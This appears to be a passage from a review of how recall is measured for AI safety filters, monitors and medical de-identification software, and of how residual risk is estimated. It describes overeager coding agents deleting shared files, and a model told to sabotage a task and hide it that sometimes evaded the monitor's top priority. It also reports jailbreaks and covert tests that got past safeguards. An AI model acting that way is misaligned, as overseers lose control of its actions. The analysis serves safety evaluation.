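Effort can also be measured in money, which puts automated and human attacks on the same scale. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to find how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested them under identical conditions, which makes the results easier to compare than those from separate bounty campaigns. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For those two, the test gives only a minimum cost, equal to what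 FAR.AI spent on them without success.

If attempts are independent, each costs *c*, and the filter's miss rate is *m*, an attacker will spend *c*/*m* on average to get one past it. If an attempt cost ten cents, for example, getting past the filter would cost $10 on average at 99% recall, $100 at 99.9%, and $1,000 at 99.99%. Each tenfold reduction in the miss rate multiplies the attacker's cost by ten, but software that writes rewordings at a tenth of the price would cancel that gain.

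Even when a break is hard to find, it may take almost no effort to use after somebody publishes it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity scale that takes this into account. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the user, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. It follows the example of CVSS, a scale security teams use to rate software flaws. An operator would learn more from a list of known breaks graded this way than from a count that treats them all alike, though the list would still leave out undiscovered breaks.

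### GAO's covert tests

Red-teamers in a bounty programme work with the developer's permission, often on special accounts. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, instead tested four commercial services covertly to see whether its staff could get past their safeguards. GAO had written in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

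After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO used usage statistics to pick the most popular services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO labels the results A to D instead of naming the services.

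All four services produced a plan in less than 12 hours, and GAO judged each plan feasible after checking it through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. This is a much more demanding harm check than a rubric because it tests whether the plan would work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* adds that the information was not new, but that the services combined it into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months.

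In every test, GAO's prompts triggered some response from the safeguards, such as a refusal, the removal of information or the suspension of an account, but GAO then got around it with common techniques. Recall per message was therefore above zero on every service, and could have been high, even though each attempt as a whole succeeded. Calculating a miss rate would require knowing how many harmful prompts GAO sent and how many of them passed.

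Four successes in four attempts are limited evidence of how often such an attempt would work. If every attempt had the same chance of success, four successes in a row would be more than 5% likely only if that chance were above 47%. The 47% figure would apply only to GAO's testers and these two subjects. The results also don't support a ranking of the services, because each service was tested with one scenario and a difference between two services might come from the subject.

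GAO's tests also do not contradict the results for Anthropic's classifiers, because GAO asked about conventional explosives, drones and firearms, which those classifiers do not cover. The operator chooses which subjects a filter covers, and a filter with perfect recall on those subjects would still let other requests through. GAO tested whole services, so its results combine these gaps in coverage with the filters' misses and the models' failures to refuse.

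Account suspension is the one safeguard in these tests that a bounty programme can easily leave out, and it limits how many attempts a user can make. Suppose an operator suspends an account at its third flag, and the filter misses 1% of independent attempts. A user with one account has about a 3% chance of getting something through before the suspension, compared with 63% if they could make 100 attempts. A user who can open 33 accounts gets at least 99 attempts, which raises the chance to about 63% again. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the operator can tell that the accounts belong to the same person.

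## From missed text to harm: residual risk

Residual risk is the chance of harm that remains after a filter has run. It depends on both how much text the filter misses and what people can do with that text, so two filters with the same miss rate can leave very different risks. If a filter is meant to remove identifying details from patient notes, a missed surname may be enough to identify the patient, but a missed admission date rarely is. Similarly, a threat that gets past a safety classifier can frighten its target at once, whereas one answer about chemistry may be useless to a person who needs thirty more.

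### From a leaked identifier to an identified patient

For a shared medical note, the risk to the patient is the product of three chances:

risk = chance that an identifier leaks × chance that someone tries to use it × chance that it then identifies the patient.

The last probability depends on the kind of identifier. A direct identifier, such as a full name or a phone number, can single out a person on its own. An indirect identifier, or quasi-identifier, such as a date of birth, a postcode or an occupation, does so only in combination with others. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) adds that a text can reveal personal information through its writing style, which no list of identifiers covers.

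Suppose a hospital shares one note for each of 10,000 patients, and its software has a 2% chance of missing each identifier, independently of the others. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance that someone attacks the collection, and that the attacker would identify half the patients whose notes leaked enough identifiers to make this possible.

| What each note contains | Leaks needed | Chance that enough leaks | Patients identified, on average |
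|---|---|---|---|
| One surname | 1 | 2% | 10 |
| Five quasi-identifiers | 2 | 0.4% | 2 |
| Twenty quasi-identifiers | 2 | 6% | 30 |

The miss rate is the same in every row, but the risk varies about fifteenfold. Quasi-identifiers carry less risk than a surname when a note has five of them, but more when it has twenty.

An attacker would probably search the whole collection, so the average in the first row combines a 90% chance that nobody attacks with a 10% chance that an attacker identifies about 100 patients.

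### Scaiano's framework

In *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016) turned this chain into formulas. They assume that one leaked direct identifier always identifies the patient. The risk from direct identifiers therefore depends on the share of documents in which the software catches every instance, which they call all-or-nothing recall. On the 2006 i2b2 records, a rule-based tool caught 80% of direct identifiers but removed all of them from only 19% of documents.

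Their formula for the risk from direct identifiers is

1 − Π(1 − *h* × *w*ᵢ × (1 − *r*ᵢ)), multiplying over each type of identifier *i*,

where *w*ᵢ is the share of documents that contain that type, *r*ᵢ is the all-or-nothing recall for it, and *h* is the chance that an attacker recognises a leaked identifier as real. If the software simply deletes what it finds, anything left is obviously real and *h* is 1.

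For quasi-identifiers, the framework counts a patient as identified if at least two different ones leak in the same document. Scaiano and colleagues chose two because a date of birth and a postal code together are unique for almost everyone in Canada and the Netherlands, and for about 63% of people in the United States. The risk is the chance that *X* ≥ 2, where *X* follows a binomial distribution with *n* trials and a success probability of

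*h* × (1 − *r*ᵐ).

Here *n* is the average number of distinct quasi-identifiers in a document, *m* is the average number of times each appears, and *r* is recall per instance. The formula assumes that misses are independent, so it tends to overestimate risk. Without the factor *h*, it predicted that 47% of the i2b2 documents would leak two or more quasi-identifiers, but only 37% did.

The last step multiplies each risk by the chance that someone attempts an attack. For a public release, the framework sets this chance to 1. For a restricted release, the analyst fills in checklists about the recipient's security, contract, motives and technical means, and converts the answers into a subjective probability.

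Scaiano and colleagues applied the framework to 120 documents from the University of Michigan Medical School:

| | Recall per instance | Leak rate | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.74% |
| Quasi-identifiers | 87.6% | 12.4% | 0.22% |

The software missed quasi-identifiers five times as often as direct identifiers, but they posed less than a third of the risk. Someone using recall alone to decide what to improve would have wrongly prioritized quasi-identifiers.

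The estimates depend heavily on *h*, which Scaiano and colleagues set at 0.1. They multiply the risk by *h* only for types of direct identifier with an all-or-nothing recall of at least 0.9, because leaks may be easier to spot when there are many. The estimated risk therefore jumps at that threshold. For an identifier that appears in every document, it is 1% at 90% recall and 11% at 89% recall. The framework can also underestimate the risk for patients with very rare diseases, for whom one quasi-identifier may be enough. Several of the researchers worked for or had a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, which develops de-identification software.

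### Hiding in plain sight

The value of 0.1 comes from *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2013), which tests a method that replaces each identifier the software finds with a realistic fake. If the software just blanks out the names it finds, a note might read "Mrs [NAME] came with her sister Ingrid", and a reader can tell that Ingrid is a real name the software missed. With replacement, the note might read "Mrs Carter came with her sister Ingrid", and the reader can't tell which name is real.

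They tested this on 81 progress notes from oncology and family practice. Two people trained to extract data from medical charts and a specialist in health informatics read the notes, and they failed to recognise about 90% of the leaked identifiers. If that held for software with a recall of 94%, readers would recognise a tenth of the 6% that leaked, and the effective recall would be 99.4%. The researchers called the study a pilot and asked for larger tests.

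The way the software chooses its fakes also affects the risk. Suppose a note mentions "Smith" ten times, and the software replaces nine of them with "Jones" but misses one. An attacker may guess that the remaining "Smith" is the real name. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) compared this consistent replacement with random replacement and with a method that uses a Markov model to choose the fakes. The Markov method protected privacy better than consistent replacement.

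### How attackers did

Recall does not measure whether leaks stay hidden, so researchers have asked people to attack the processed notes. *No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) argues that precision and recall are not enough to judge a text anonymisation system.

The most reassuring result comes from *Can Physicians Recognize Their Own Patients in De-identified Notes?* by Meystre, Shen and colleagues. They de-identified 86 patients' discharge summaries from a veterans' hospital in Salt Lake City and showed them to 19 doctors who had worked on the same wards. The doctors thought they recognised four patients from details such as a procedure or a scan, but could not correctly name any of them.

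With no successes among 86 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3.4%. Six of the 19 doctors had spent only two weeks on the wards in the previous six months, so they may never have met many of the patients. The study tested whether doctors would remember a patient, which is a different task from searching a note for leaked names.

*Resilience of clinical text de-identified with "hiding in plain sight"* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2020) tested that search directly. Four readers, two of them from the institution that produced the notes, looked for leaks in 200 documents from two healthcare organisations. On average they found 26.8% of the leaks, well over twice the rate in the pilot, and 37.2% of the items they marked were real leaks.

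| Type of identifier | Share of leaks found | Share of marked items that were leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation names | 45% | 55% |
| Dates | 32% | 26% |
| Doctors' names | 25% | 37% |
| Patients' names | 23% | 57% |
| Patients' ages | 9% | 37% |

Readers from the institution found 32% of leaks and outsiders found 22%, so local knowledge helped. A single value of *h* does not reflect this difference.

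Software can find even more. In an earlier experiment on 800 outpatient notes from Washington State, an attacker copied the defender's own method:

1. Label everything that looks like an identifier in half of the notes, most of which are fakes.
2. Train a model to find such identifiers.
3. Run the model on the other half.
4. Look by hand for identifiers that the model failed to mark, and treat those as leaks.

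The attack works because the new model learns from text in which the defender's software has replaced the identifiers it found, so the identifiers the new model misses are likely to be ones the software missed too. The attacker found 211 of 310 leaked identifiers (68%) but also mistook 191 fake identifiers for real ones, so about half of the identifiers the attacker flagged were real.

The newest test suggests the opposite. In *GHMSCHRFT*, Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026) built de-identification software for Dutch medical reports with a recall of about 98.5%. Five readers examined 100 processed reports, including all 50 from the internal test set in which the software had missed something. One of the researchers had judged 32 of those 50 to be effectively clean because only a meaningless fragment, such as a single digit, remained. That left 21 leaks among 1,039 fakes.

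No reader found more than three of the 21 leaks, and together they found five. Each also wrongly marked between 24 and 55 passages. Builtjes and colleagues calculate that readers who picked items at random would have done about as well. But with only 21 leaks, the 95% interval for the best reader runs from 3.0% to 36.3%, which is too wide to rule out the 2020 result of 26.8%. None of the five readers used software like the attacker's in Washington State.

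These results change the Michigan estimates considerably. If attackers recognised 27% of leaks instead of 10%, the risk from direct identifiers would rise from 0.74% to as much as 2%, and if they recognised 68%, to as much as 5%. The risk from quasi-identifiers could rise faster, because an attacker has to recognise two of them. It would rise from 0.22% to at most 1.6% at the 27% recognition rate and at most 10% at the 68% rate.

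### What remains when no identifier leaks

In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) adapted Scaiano's chain to UK research databases. They multiplied the chance of a leak by the chance that an attacker recognises it and the chance that an attacker can access the notes. They estimated the first at 1% to 3%, based on the recall of the best software, and the other two at near zero.

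A recognition rate near zero is hard to reconcile with attackers who found 27% and 68% of leaks. The leak rate is also per identifier, so a note with many identifiers is more likely to contain a leak. The conclusion that the total risk is very low therefore depends mostly on restricted access. UK researchers typically work inside a secure computing environment, where the operator vets them, records what they do and can stop them from bringing in other data to match against the notes. If the same notes were on a public website, the access factor would be 1.

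The review also describes two ways to identify a patient without any leaked identifier. An attacker might reverse the code that turns a hospital number into a research number, or recognise an unusual combination of events. Ford and colleagues give the example of a person who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. An analyst can count how many people share each combination of values in a table, but the facts in a free-text note are unknown until someone reads it or software extracts them, so the reviewers consider this risk unquantifiable.

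There is little direct evidence about real attacks. Ford and colleagues cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one targeted data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified about 13 people per 100,000. They also cite a study that found no cases of re-identification or harm after breaches of more than 90 million US health records, though patients harmed by a breach may never learn the cause.

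Researchers don't agree on what to measure either. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers and found six distinct notions of privacy. One approach is to count the facts that a reader can still infer after redaction, whatever words express them. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) did this with 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state. It broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, each a single fact that a reader could infer. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer works there.

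The researchers also wrote 187 confidentiality policies and marked which propositions each policy protects. Language models then redacted the texts, and another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged which propositions a reader could still infer.

| Method | Protected facts removed | Other facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking words and phrases, 11 models | 36–52% | 73–85% |
| Two rounds of rewriting, GPT-5-mini | 80.9% | 37.6% |

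Masking left about half or more of the protected facts in place. The best rewriting method removed four-fifths of them but also destroyed most of the information the policies allowed. High recall for names and numbers would not reveal that protected facts remain, because those facts are in ordinary words.

The choice of judge could bias these figures in either direction. A more capable reader than GPT-4.1-mini might infer more from the same text, but a model trained on these public emails might have memorized a fact instead of inferring it. Ochs and Habernal raise this second objection to attacks on redacted text in general, and suspect that researchers largely overestimate how well such attacks work. Memorization seems to have had a small effect here, because when Jeon and colleagues removed the evidence for a proposition from the text, the judge labeled the proposition inferable only 2.6%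 of the time.

Ochs and Habernal conclude that only truly private data can settle how well such attacks work, and that public researchers can't get it. Their objection applies less to the hiding-in-plain-sight experiments, in which people searched hospital notes they had not seen before.

### The same chain for safety classifiers

A similar chain leads from a missed message to harm:

risk = chance that someone tries × chance that enough harmful answers get past the filter × chance that the answers are good enough to use × chance that nobody stops the user in time.

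The number of answers needed affects two of these factors. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful exchanges, the user asks each question once, and a slower monitor, which reviews conversations afterward, flags 5% of the exchanges the filter missed.

| Answers needed | All get through, misses independent | All get through, one trick works on every question | Later monitor flags at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
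| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | practically zero | 5% | 79% |

Later monitoring matters most against a user with a universal jailbreak. Even a weak monitor will probably detect such a user if they need 30 answers, but seldom if they need only one.

A flag helps only if it leads to action before the user has all the answers. A user who asks all 30 questions in an afternoon and saves the answers still has them when the operator closes the account a week later. The last column also assumes that the trick that got text past the filter does not also get it past the monitor.

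A complete set of instructions is dangerous on its own, much as a name can identify someone without other details. But a series of innocent answers may become dangerous only when the user combines them, as a date of birth and a postcode may together identify someone. A classifier that judges each exchange separately could pass every answer in such a series without any change in its measured recall, because no single answer counts as harmful.

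### Anthropic's sustained-guidance argument

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reasons along this chain. Level 3 is the company's set of protections for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument has four steps:

1. A person without expertise would need help with dozens of queries over weeks or months.
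2. To get that much help past the filters, the person would need a universal jailbreak that keeps the answers accurate and detailed.
3. Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and most make the answers worse.
4. When one becomes public, Anthropic can usually detect it and fix the filter quickly.

Some of the evidence for the third step comes from a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. That is equivalent to losing nearly half of the remaining people at each further question, although some may have lost interest instead of failing. People who had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work to get the eighth.

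As in its classifier papers, Anthropic graded the answers by counting specific details. The table compares the average score of the successful jailbreaks with that of a model without safeguards.

| Question | Jailbreak | Pass mark | Unguarded model | Jailbreak as share of unguarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 6 | 8.25 | 75% |
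| 5 | 5.1 | 5 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5.0 | 5 | 7.2 | 69% |

Across the eight questions, the jailbreaks extracted about 69% as many details as the unguarded model gave. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher than the unguarded model on the second question, although Anthropic describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher.

The scores are also weak evidence of how good a jailbroken answer could become. The average is within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that participants probably moved on as soon as they passed. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have a reason to keep asking for a better answer.

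For the fourth step, Anthropic tested how quickly it could repair a classifier. It split about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date, had language models write variations on attacks from the earlier half, and trained a new classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, though Anthropic says deploying it could take days. Both halves came from the same red-teaming data, so a new kind of attack might be harder to block.

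Anthropic expects highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The gaps would seriously disrupt a user who needs fresh advice every day for months, but would do less to stop one who can wait for a working jailbreak and ask dozens of questions at once. Anthropic acknowledges that somebody might get a full plan in a short time and carry it out later without the model, but it considers this less likely and provisionally leaves such threats out of its main analysis.

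The company also says that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance or that involve routes to a weapon it did not study. It thinks users are unlikely to assemble dangerous knowledge from innocent-looking questions, because it designed the classifiers to block such attempts. The public challenge did not test whether they do.

Anthropic uses a qualitative standard, which requires it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It does not multiply the factors into a final probability, and writes that the risk "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". A lower miss rate strengthens the obstacles, but nobody can convert it into a number of attacks prevented.

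### Severity and linked factors

De-identification is an imperfect guide here because the harms differ so much in size. An identified patient can lose a job or a relationship, while a weapon could kill thousands of people. A one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as a 1% chance of a single death, and no red-teaming exercise is large enough to measure a chance that small. A developer also can't let testers build a weapon to see whether the answers work, whereas a hospital can hire people to attack its own notes and count the patients they identify.

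A single answer is enough for many other harms, such as a threat, a fake intimate image, working malicious code, or advice on suicide methods for someone in crisis. In these cases, the miss rate per message is much closer to the rate of harm, and an argument that assumes dozens of queries does not apply.

Multiplying average chances can also give the wrong answer when the factors are linked. Suppose 99% of the people who try to misuse a model are casual users and 1% are experts:

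| | Casual users | Experts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get past the filter | 0.1% | 50% | 0.6% |
| Can use the answer | 1% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Both | 0.001% | 25% | 0.25% |

The true risk is 0.25% per person, about 28 times the 0.009% obtained by multiplying the two averages. The experts account for almost all the risk because they are good at both steps.

De-identification has the same problem, because software is more likely to miss unusual surnames, which are also more likely than common ones to identify the patient. In other cases, missed text can be less harmful, because the disguises that get a request past a filter can also make the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues found this when they tested jailbroken models on science questions.

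A trial that covers several steps at once removes the need to multiply separate estimates for each step. Anthropic ran one with 24 people who had scientific backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could use only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

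The unguarded group did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, even though Anthropic gave it an extra day because of technical problems. The jailbreak got virology answers out of the model, but those answers did not noticeably improve the plans. A test that counted only misses would still have recorded them as a failure of the filter.

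With eight people per group, however, the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference, of roughly 1.5 standard deviations. It also tested only one jailbreak on one task, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks weaken the model as much.

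## What developers' published recall figures show and omit

Developers publish recall figures mainly in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and in engineers' blog posts. Most figures come with only a few sentences about the test, but a figure's meaning depends largely on the details in those sentences.

### The two tiers of OpenAI's biology filter

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives separate results for the two tiers of its biology filter:

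| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test items | Texts that represent production traffic | Hard cases |
| Labels | Synthetic | Biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The filter blocks a text only if both tiers flag it, so its recall is the share of dangerous texts that the first tier escalates multiplied by the share of those that the second tier flags. The card gives neither share, so multiplying the two recalls, which gives about 80%, does not establish the filter's recall.

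The topic classifier's 96.0% recall is for all texts about biology, most of which are harmless. Suppose a test set has 10,000 texts about biology, of which 100 are dangerous. At 96.0% recall, the classifier misses 400 texts. Those 400 could include all the dangerous texts or none, so its recall on dangerous texts could be anything from 0% to 100%. Recall is probably high for plain questions about a virus and lower for requests disguised as another subject.

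The monitor's 83.8% recall was measured on cases that OpenAI chose for their difficulty. Some were borderline, and others were successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The earlier version would score zero on those misses, however well it did on everything else. Recall on ordinary dangerous requests is therefore probably higher than 83.8%, although testing on past misses cannot show whether the new version overlooks anything the old one caught.

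These results are consistent with very different recalls for the whole filter. If the first tier escalates 99% of the dangerous texts in real traffic and the second flags 97% of those, the filter catches 96%. It catches only 59% if many users disguise their requests, so that the first tier escalates 70% and the second flags 84% of those. The filter also runs at several points in each exchange, so it may still catch a dangerous exchange that it missed earlier.

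The main problem with multiplying the two tiers' recalls is that OpenAI measured them on different texts. Overlap between the tiers' misses matters less. If OpenAI had run both tiers on the same dangerous texts and measured the same two recalls, the cascade's recall would be between 79.8% (if the tiers never missed the same text) and 83.8% (if the second tier also missed everything the first did). The product, 80.4%, would then be wrong by a few percentage points at most.

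To measure the filter's recall, a developer would run one representative set of dangerous texts through both tiers and record what each tier did with every text. The records would also show how many texts each tier missed.

The card gives no sample size for either figure. The monitor's rounded recall and precision could both come from a test with as few as 105 dangerous texts, in which it flagged 88 of them and raised 48 false alarms. The 95% interval for recall would then run from about 75% to 90%. With 1,000 dangerous texts, it would run from 81% to 86%.

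### The 98.7% in the o3 card

Three months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI reported a much higher recall in its system card for o3 and o4-mini. Red-teamers had spent about 1,000 hours trying to get dangerous biological help from the models, and had flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then ran a reasoning monitor on the saved conversations to simulate what it would have blocked. The monitor missed four of the 309, a recall of 98.7%, with a 95% interval from 96.7% to 99.6%. The interval should be somewhat wider if a few red-teamers produced many similar conversations.

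The same monitor could produce both the 98.7% and the 83.8% figures, because the two tests selected conversations differently. The o3 test used conversations in which the model had given an unsafe answer, whether or not they were hard for a monitor to classify. The later test deliberately included jailbreaks that had already got past a monitor.

The o3 test also replayed finished conversations, so the 98.7% is an average recall over fixed attacks and doesn't account for users who try a new wording after a block. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it relies on additional human monitoring to deal with users who adapt.

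### Claude Code's action classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports results for both stages of a cascade on the same items. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the coding assistant may run a command without asking the user. The main danger is that the assistant exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting shared files when asked to tidy up. The first stage gives a fast yes or no, and the second reasons at length about whatever the first flagged.

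| Test set | Items | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |
| Employees' ordinary actions | 10,000 | 8.5% wrongly flagged | 0.4% wrongly blocked |

The table shows that the whole cascade has a recall of 83% on the overeager actions. The second stage blocks about 89% of the overeager actions it receives (0.83/0.934) and clears about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It causes more of the misses than the first stage does, but without it the system would block one ordinary action in 12.

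A 17% miss rate on 52 actions is about nine misses, so its 95% interval runs from about 8% to 30%. The interval for the synthetic set runs from 4% to 7%. The first stage's 6.6% would be 3.4 actions out of 52, which is impossible in a single run, so it may be an average over several runs.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so the test set excludes overeager actions that went unnoticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide which parts of a session the classifier should read. The 17% is therefore probably somewhat lower than the miss rate on new actions of the same kind.

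Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. It might, for example, treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. This explanation is more useful to users than the percentage because they can learn from it to be careful with vague instructions.

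In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier blocked a larger share of dangerous commands. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. It then compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
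| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 (89%) |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 (11%) |
| Total | 143 (13.6%) | 910 (86.4%) | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Adding a tester's review to the classifier would therefore have raised recall from 89.0% to only 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, recall would have risen to 90.5%.

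The post does not report how many different dangerous commands the study used. If the study reused a handful of them, the 1,053 trials would provide good evidence about the testers but much less about the classifier. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while whether an action was overeager often depended on what the user had meant. The recalls of 89% and 83% therefore do not show that the classifier improved between the two posts.

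Anthropic reports that its classifier's miss rate on attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. These attacks included some that Anthropic had seen and a held-out set that it had not. On the held-out set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. If the old miss rate on the held-out set was also 12%, the new one would be about 8%. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

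Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test, with a false-negative rate of 81% on 128 ambiguous permission scenarios. Neither this figure nor the 17% figure is auto mode's general miss rate. Many risky actions in the stress test never reached the classifier because auto mode allows file edits inside a project without checking them, so counting them measures the system's coverage as well as the classifier's accuracy.

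### Refusals and flag rates in the GPT-6 Astra card

The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 contains several percentages that readers could mistake for a classifier's recall:

| Result | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The model responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests | The model without filters |
| The model refused 97.3% of high-risk biology jailbreaks | The model without filters |
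| The system refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse | The model and its safeguards together |
| A monitor flagged 0.063% of simulated coding tasks as seriously misaligned | A flag rate |

The second result depends heavily on how OpenAI chose the test prompts, which attacker models had written to defeat earlier OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, refused only 5.8% of them. OpenAI says the low scores of earlier models are expected and do not represent their performance on real traffic. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training.

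The 82.9% figure comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. Its test counts complete blocks and "soft" refusals toward this figure. A reply is a soft refusal if a panel of models classifies it as not really answering the request. Such a reply may still contain something useful, so a stricter rule would give a lower figure.

The flag rate comes from 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI ran with both models. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 times for Astra. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The monitor judged the models partly by their written reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's.

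If the monitor caught 80% of the older model's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the true rates would be nearly the same, at 0.17% and 0.16%. Such a large difference in recall may be unlikely, since OpenAI expects many highly destructive actions to be recognisable without the model's reasoning. But comparing the models' true rates from their flag rates requires knowing the monitor's recall on each model.

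OpenAI reports the combined performance of the two tiers of its misuse monitor, which covers biological, chemical and cyber risks. This is better than testing each tier separately. The test set includes borderline or high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations found by the company's investigators, and synthetic cases of behaviour not seen in traffic. Because OpenAI built the set to be challenging, the result does not estimate the share of dangerous requests that the monitor catches in everyday use. The result would also change with the mix of the three sources.

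Recall measured on one model may not carry over to the next, because part of the filter reads the guarded model's internal activity, and OpenAI trains and tunes that part separately for each model. An appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, gives refusal rates for both but refers readers to the GPT-5.6 card for details of the safeguards. Even if the design is the same, recall measured on GPT-5.6 would need checking on the new models.

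### When a referral counts as a catch

Many filters can allow an item, block it, or refer it to a person if it is doubtful. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) show how much the treatment of referrals can matter in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. They audited their own filter, CASCADE, on 5,000 texts, of which 3,479 were malicious. CASCADE looks for prompt injections, which are pieces of text planted to make a language model disobey its instructions.

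The filter blocked 28 of the malicious texts and referred 3,269 to a person. Its recall was 94.77% if a referral counts as a catch and 0.80% if only a block does. The false positive rate was 11.70% under the first rule and 1.51% under the second. The filter referred 68.5% of all the texts, which would be unworkable for most services.

The recall of the filter and its reviewers together lies between the two figures:

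share blocked + share referred × reviewers' recall.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş also ran a version in which a language model examined some of the referrals and turned 1,492 of them into blocks, 1,443 of which were correct. Both versions have a recall of 94.77% when referrals count as catches. The table shows how far they differ once the reviewers' own recall matters:

| Assumption about reviewers | Without the language model | With it |
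|---|---|---|
| They catch everything referred to them | 95% | 95% |
| They catch 80% | 76% | 84% |
| They catch 13.6%, like the testers in Anthropic's study | 14% | 49% |
| They catch nothing | 1% | 42% |

The third row may be too pessimistic, because those testers were approving commands during a coding task, and trained reviewers would probably do better. But the testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and a team reading two-thirds of all traffic could lose concentration in the same way.

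A similar choice arises with the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own models internally. The monitor gives each problem a priority and pages the security team only for the highest. In tests where the company told Astra to sabotage a task and hide the sabotage, the model sometimes avoided the highest priority. A lower-priority flag could count as a detection, but it would not have brought the same urgent response.

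The audit also found problems that summary figures would not have shown. The filter made 24 of its 28 correct blocks during the first 48 requests, while it was still calibrating itself. All 23 harmless texts that it blocked had triggered a check meant for outputs, usually because they contained words such as "password". Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discovered this only by comparing the records of individual decisions. An early version of their paper mistakenly presented one component's results as those of the whole system.

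The test set was also flawed, because about two-thirds of its texts were inside one of five fixed templates, and the template alone revealed whether the text was malicious. A rule based only on the template would have caught 73% of the malicious texts with no false positives. On distinct texts without templates, the filter's recall was 86% and its false positive rate was 21%, compared with 95% and 12% overall.

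### What to publish beside the figure

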